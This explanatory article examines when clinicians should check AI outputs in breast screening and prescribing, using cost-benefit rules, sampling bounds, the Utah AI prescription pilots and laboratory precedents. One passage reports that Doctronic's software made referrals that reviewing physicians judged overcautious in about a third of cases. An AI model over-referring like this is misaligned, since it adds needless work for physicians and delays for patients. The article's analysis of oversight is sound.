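Only about 0.12% of the clearances were wrong. With the other values unchanged, checking them is worthwhile only if catching a missed cancer is worth more than about 1,100 units. If one minute of reading is 0.5 units, 1,100 units equal about 37 hours of a reader's time. About 23 of those hours are the reading itself, and the rest represent the harm of recalling healthy women by mistake.

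### Which numbers a service can measure

The effort, *c*, is the easiest number to measure because most image workstations can log how long a case stays open. But a single average can be misleading. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists spent about six times as long on examinations where the AI raised an alert as on those it tagged as normal.

A service can also estimate *f* from its own records. Consensus conferences in PRAIM recalled about 1,900 women without cancer out of roughly 155,000 whose mammograms the AI had marked as normal, so *f* was about 1.2%.

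A service learns *p* for flags from the biopsies and scans that follow, but for clearances it needs random confirmatory tests or years of follow-up. American hospitals may soon get less help from vendors, because from 28 December 2026 a federal rule will stop requiring certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

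A service can measure *d* by planting cases with known errors among the routine ones and counting how many of those errors its readers catch. Records of errors caught in routine work are not enough, because they don't show how many the readers missed. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, because a reader who spots every swapped patient name may still miss a faint distortion.

*L* and *K* are partly judgements. A service can count the biopsies and weeks of anxiety that follow a needless recall, but it has to judge how many of them one earlier cancer diagnosis is worth.

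The rule also adds up harm without regard to who bears it. Suppose a patient needs an interpreter before a clinician can confirm the history that the software used. If the check takes ten times the usual effort, the break-even error rate for that patient is 8.8%. A service that followed the rule strictly would leave her output unchecked at a 5% chance of error, while checking other patients' outputs at 2%. The service may reasonably decide to give every patient a minimum check, however much effort it takes.

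An average error rate can also hide a group of patients for whom the software works badly. Suppose the software is wrong for 5% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and for 0.56% of the rest. The overall error rate is then 1%, and the service would check nobody. The service can fix this by doing the calculation separately for each group, provided that someone has measured each group's error rate.

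Patients' wishes do not appear in the formula either. A patient may want a doctor to check her result even though this will probably change nothing, or may accept a higher risk of error to be treated sooner.

### What extra reviews have cost in screening

Two European services have counted what it takes to review the cases that an AI flags on top of ordinary double reading. The Hungarian service in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* recalled 70 more women and found 24 more cancers across an extended pilot and routine use. Its radiologists reviewed 2,210 flagged cases to do so, or 92 for each cancer. (Adding the 396 flags from the initial pilot would give 2,606, but the extended pilot covered the same women at that site again.)

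Three radiologists separately reviewed every flagged case in the extended pilot, so the number of readings was higher. In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two readers and a programme director discussed each case that the AI added. The study compared the numbers of consensus meetings and recalls with and without the AI in 15,356 women.

| Service | Extra cases | Extra readings | Extra recalls | Extra cancers | Readings per extra cancer |
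|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, extended pilot | 1,024 | 3,072 | 22 | 13 | 236 |
| Hungary, routine use | 1,186 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 108 |
| Germany | 861 | 2,583 | 149 | 10 | 258 |

Even the German figure is far below the 1,200 or more readings that an ordinary second reader needs. But reading time alone doesn't show how many healthy women are recalled. The German service recalled about 14 for each extra cancer, compared with fewer than two in Hungary over both phases.

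The Hungarian reviews took little extra work. During routine use, each of the three reviewers had about 56 flagged cases a month, which added less than 3% to the roughly 25,000 screens each normally read in a year.

A service should also ask what it gains by checking the least suspicious cases the AI flags. The Hungarian researchers estimated that if the AI had flagged only the more suspicious cases in routine use, the radiologists would have reviewed 457 cases instead of 1,186, recalled 24 women instead of 48, and found 10 cancers instead of 11. The other 729 reviews found one cancer and led to 23 needless recalls.

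With the example's values of 0.5 for a review and 10 for a needless recall, the total for all 1,186 reviews is about 88 units per cancer found. That is below 100, so the whole step appears worthwhile. But the average is that low only because of the first 457 reviews, which covered the suspicious cases and came to about 37 units per cancer. The last 729 reviews found one cancer, at nearly 600 units.

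That doesn't settle whether the service should stop at 457. On the same scale, the Dutch programme uses about 665 units for each cancer its second readers add. If that is acceptable, so are the last 729 Hungarian reviews. A programme could set *L* by asking how much it already does to find one more cancer and whether it still thinks that is worthwhile.

*L* also varies between cancers. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found in Germany were of a type that usually grows slowly, which raises the possibility of overdiagnosis. Four of the 13 cancers the AI missed were triple-negative, a type that is often aggressive and has fewer treatment options. Radiologists had found all four. Counting cancers may therefore understate the value of a human check on the AI's clearances, though these numbers are small.

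The study also estimated that if the AI had replaced one radiologist instead of joining two, the service would have missed five of the 115 cancers. A second radiologist, added to one radiologist and the AI, would therefore make 15,356 readings to find five more cancers, or one for every 3,070 readings. In England, second readers who follow another person find more than twice as many cancers per reading. The estimate used an average reader and did not count interval cancers, so it is only a rough guide to what a second person would add.

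Some flags may not need a meeting. The German researchers found no cancers among the cases that the AI gave its top score solely because of calcium specks with a regional score below 75. Skipping those cases would save effort, apparently without missing any cancers. But the researchers noticed this after seeing the results, so a service should test the exclusion on new cases first.

### Why clinicians may check less than a service wants

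A service can set the right amount of checking and still not get it, because the person who does the checking bears most of *c* and often little of *L*. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict mathematically. A worker chooses how much of a task to hand to an AI and how hard to check the result, weighing her own effort against what success and failure mean to her. Her employer has more at stake in the outcome and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

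One of their illustrative settings shows how the worker's and employer's interests diverge. The AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker 75%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to her employer. Suppose doing the task herself takes her 2.5 units of effort, and the employer bears 30% of that burden.

If the clinician hands the task to the AI and does not check its output, the chance of success falls by ten percentage points. She loses 1.4 units as a result but saves 2.5, for a net gain of 1.1. Her employer loses 2.6 and saves 0.75, for a net loss of 1.85. She has not misjudged the AI's accuracy and is not biased towards trusting it.

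In the model, checking is worthwhile for the worker if the AI's error rate, times her chance of catching an error, times her gain from correcting it, is greater than the effort of checking. This is close to the rule above, but the model assumes that a check never overturns a correct output, so it somewhat overstates the value of checking.

The clinician's behaviour can also change abruptly. Her payoff rises or falls in proportion to the share of work she hands over to the AI, so it is usually best for her to hand over everything or nothing. A slightly better AI or a slightly longer queue can make her switch from one to the other. A manager who expects checking to decline gradually might therefore get no warning before it stops.

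A more accurate AI can result in more errors reaching patients. In the first example, 2% of outputs are wrong and clinicians catch 60% of these, so 0.8% reach patients. If an update reduces the error rate to 1.2%, checking is no longer worthwhile, so clinicians stop and the whole 1.2% reaches patients. Under the rule, this is an improvement, because the saved effort and the avoided false corrections outweigh the extra errors. A service that has promised patients fewer errors would have to keep checking anyway.

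Workload affects both sides of the rule. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people relied on AI more for harder tasks, even where it was less accurate, and checked less under time pressure or mental strain. If a long queue triples the value of each minute and haste halves the share of errors a clinician catches, the break-even error rate rises from 1.3% to 5.9%, and she would skip checks that were clearly worthwhile when she was less busy.

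Telling the clinician to be more careful doesn't change any of these numbers. A service can reduce *c* by opening the earlier images automatically, or raise *d* by training readers on the AI's typical misses. It can also set aside time for checks so that she doesn't have to take it from her next patient.

The model is a theory about rational workers, and nobody has shown that clinicians behave exactly like this. Clinicians also have reasons to check out of professional pride, fear of blame and concern for the patient, so assuming they have a low personal stake would understate their motivation. But the model explains why a clinician who checks less isn't necessarily lazy or ignorant.

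### How much a clean sample can prove

Once errors seem rare, a service may want to check a random sample instead of every output. If a share *e* of outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* checks find no errors, the service can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Outputs checked, no errors found | Upper limit if the check catches every error | Upper limit if it catches 60% |
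|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% |

The last column matters because a sample with no reported errors may still contain errors that the checkers missed. Dividing 3/*n* by *d* accounts for this.

In the original example, a service needs evidence that the error rate is below the break-even rate of 1.3% before it stops checking every output. Based on the table, that takes about 230 clean checks if the checkers catch every error and about 380 if they catch 60% of errors. If each error would do ten times the harm, those numbers rise to about 2,250 and 3,750.

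One error in the sample raises the upper limit on the error rate from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. A single error in 500 checks is therefore compatible with a true error rate near 1%. The limit also applies only to the mix of patients in the sample. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients, 500 checks with no errors include about 50 of its members, and the limit for that group is about 6%.

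Checking a 10% sample of outputs catches at most a tenth of the errors and does almost nothing for patients outside the sample. The purpose of sampling is to help the service notice when the software has changed, so that someone can protect later patients.

For catching errors introduced by an update, the number of checks matters more than the percentage. Suppose an update makes 3% of outputs wrong. A service that checks 10% of its 1,000 monthly outputs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error within the month. A service that checks 10% of 200 has a 46% chance. A small service should therefore check a larger share.

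### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began letting software from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne creams and gels without a doctor's visit. The pilot reduces checking in stages. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they are issued. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

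Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the testing and oversight procedures in Nolla's proposal binding for twelve months, though the parties can amend them in writing. The contract states that it is not an endorsement by Utah, and it bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

If reviewers found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be almost 3%. If they found none in 500, it could still be 0.6%. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can move to the pilot's next stage without a clean record, but it needs at least 95% agreement between its software and the reviewing physicians, and no missed "hard stops" (patients who should not receive the drug).

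With five disagreements in 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, the company reports over 96% agreement in internal tests. A hundred cases are too few to distinguish software with exactly 96% agreement from software that disagrees with physicians twice as often. The first would fail to reach 95 agreements about a fifth of the time, and the second would pass 18% of the time.

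This may not matter much for the choice of cream, since the most common side effects are dryness, redness and peeling. If a wrong choice does 5 units of harm, overturning a right one does 1, and the rest of the example stays the same, checking every prescription is worthwhile only when more than about 17% are wrong. The 95% requirement is strict enough in this case.

The hard stops are more worrying, because giving a drug to someone who should not have it can do much more harm. Requiring no misses is a less strict test than it sounds, because only the patients who should not have the drug provide evidence. If ten of the first 100 patients were in this group and the software stopped all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of such patients.

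Testing the software on invented patients could close this gap at low cost. If it correctly stopped 300 varied test patients, each with a reason not to receive the drug, the limit would fall to about 1% for the kinds of problem tested. The state already asks applicants for a demonstration or test version that officials can try to break, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

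That document also says companies should publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI alongside how often they disagree with each other. An earlier Utah pilot shows why the comparison is useful. In the pilot, Doctronic's software recommends whether to renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and then a random sample of about 10%.

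TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the pilot's first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended and wanted more information for the other 9%. The software referred 28% of requests to a physician, who judged 31% of those referrals overcautious. So out of every 100 requests, the software recommended six or seven renewals for which reviewers wanted more information, and made about nine referrals they considered unnecessary.

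According to a state presentation, *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, so the 9% disagreement rate for renewals may be less alarming than it sounds. If that is right, comparing the software with one physician can't show whether it is wrong 1% of the time or 5%, because ordinary differences of opinion hide the errors. To measure error rates that low, an audit needs a panel to decide which disagreements were mistakes, or records of what happened to the patients.

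The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. Eleven of the state medical licensing board's 14 members had objected to the Doctronic pilot in April, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state has since begun an independent evaluation. A physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews in the Nolla pilot, which should make the agreement figures easier to trust.

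The last stage is the weakest. If Nolla issued 50 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain five, and a fault that made 3% of prescriptions wrong would have a 14% chance of appearing in a month's sample. At that volume, a fixed minimum of, say, 50 reviews a month would work better, even though it would mean checking every prescription.

### What laboratories already do

Medical laboratories faced the same choice long before AI. A cervical smear is a slide of cells that a trained screener searches for early signs of cancer. As in breast screening, most slides are normal, and a missed abnormality may go unnoticed for years.

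US federal rules require laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the smears their screeners call negative, before reporting those results. The rescreened smears must include some chosen at random and some from women at higher risk of cervical cancer. When a woman has a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must also recheck any negative smears it holds from her previous five years. Screeners may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, which limits how far a laboratory can trade care for speed.

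Suppose a laboratory reports 10,000 negative smears a year, of which 50 are wrong, and rescreening catches 60% of errors. A 10% random sample will contain about five of the 50 errors, and rescreening it will catch about three. The other 47 women will still receive a wrong result. Rescreening at this level can reveal a careless screener, but it protects few of the patients whose results are wrong.

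British laboratories instead took a rapid second look at every negative slide. Suppose a full rescreen takes six minutes, and the quick look takes one minute but catches only 30% of errors. The 10% sample then takes 100 hours and finds three errors, while the quick look takes 167 hours and finds 15. Checking every slide quickly can therefore work better than checking a few carefully, if the quick look catches enough errors. A quick look at cases the AI has cleared will achieve much less if the missed disease is subtle.

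There is also a precedent for skipping human review of some results. In 1998, the FDA approved AutoPap, a machine that could clear up to a quarter of cervical smears without anyone looking at them. Human screeners examined the rest. Many programmes now test first for the virus that causes most cervical cancers, so they have far fewer smears to read.

Blood laboratories go further and send many results straight to the doctor with no human review, which they call autoverification. Software holds a result for a person to check if the analyser reports a fault, the value falls outside set limits, or the value differs too much from the patient's last result. It also holds results from samples with burst red cells, for example, because these cells leak potassium and make the patient's level look dangerously high.

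These rules find errors without anyone having to understand every part of the analyser. A breast screening service could similarly hold AI clearances for review when the image is blurred, the scanner is new, the score is close to the threshold, or the woman has reported a lump.

Blood laboratories regularly run control samples with known values, so they can discover a drifting analyser within hours. AI services mostly lack such a check. Testing each AI update on old mammograms is similar, but it would not reveal a problem with images from a new scanner.

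### Four levels of checking

These precedents suggest four levels, each with its own evidence. A service can use different levels for different outputs of the same product.

| Level | When it fits | Evidence needed to check less | What should bring more checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all | New software, or grave errors that nothing later would catch | An upper limit on the error rate below break-even, for each important group of patients | Not applicable |
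| Check selected cases | Errors cluster where the service can recognise them | Random checks of the unselected cases, with an upper limit below break-even | Serious errors among the unselected cases |
| Sample | Errors are rare and do limited harm | Stable samples, and outcome records that would expose errors without a check | A software update, a new scanner, or a jump in errors |
| Monitor only | Outcomes arrive quickly and completely enough to expose a fault | None, as this is the lowest level | Missing outcomes, or a change in the share of patients flagged |

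The clinician should compare the upper limit on the error rate, rather than the observed rate, with the break-even rate. If 100 checks find no errors, the observed rate is zero, but the upper limit is still above a break-even rate of 1.3%, so the evidence does not yet justify stopping.

On current evidence, clearances in breast screening belong at the first level, because no trial has yet shown what happens to interval cancers when nobody reads the low-scoring mammograms. The ECG clearances in EAGLE defaulted to the lowest level, with no random scans to test whether monitoring is enough.

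Moving down a level is safe only if the checks at the level above were real. Utah's draft law on clinical AI, published in November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session, tries to define a meaningful review. As Nonalgorithmic reports, the clinician must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, with authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five practices:

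- spot checks that leave some outputs unexamined
- reviews that take place once the patient already has the result
- sign-offs that establish only that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in
- default approval, where an output takes effect if no clinician intervenes
- reviews by someone with an excessive workload, or without the time or information to judge the case

By this definition, the later stages of the Nolla pilot involve no meaningful review. Sampling and later review can still be legitimate ways to monitor a low-risk product, but a service should not describe them as clinician approval of each prescription.

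A check can meet the formal conditions and still be a check in name only, so a service needs to look at what its checkers do. In the example, where 2% of outputs are wrong, clinicians can be expected to correct about 12 wrong outputs and mistakenly overturn about 29 right ones in every 1,000 checks. If they change only two, the software may be much better than assumed, or the clinicians may have stopped examining the outputs.

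A service can tell these explanations apart by planting errors in the outputs. If clinicians used to catch six planted errors in ten and now catch one, they are no longer checking properly. Other warning signs are checks that get shorter as the queue grows, difficult cases that take no longer than easy ones, and approvals that arrive in batches at the end of a shift. A service that finds these signs should give clinicians more time or fewer outputs to check. If it can do neither, it should stop asking them to sign for outputs they have not examined, and decide whether the product is safe to use with less checking.
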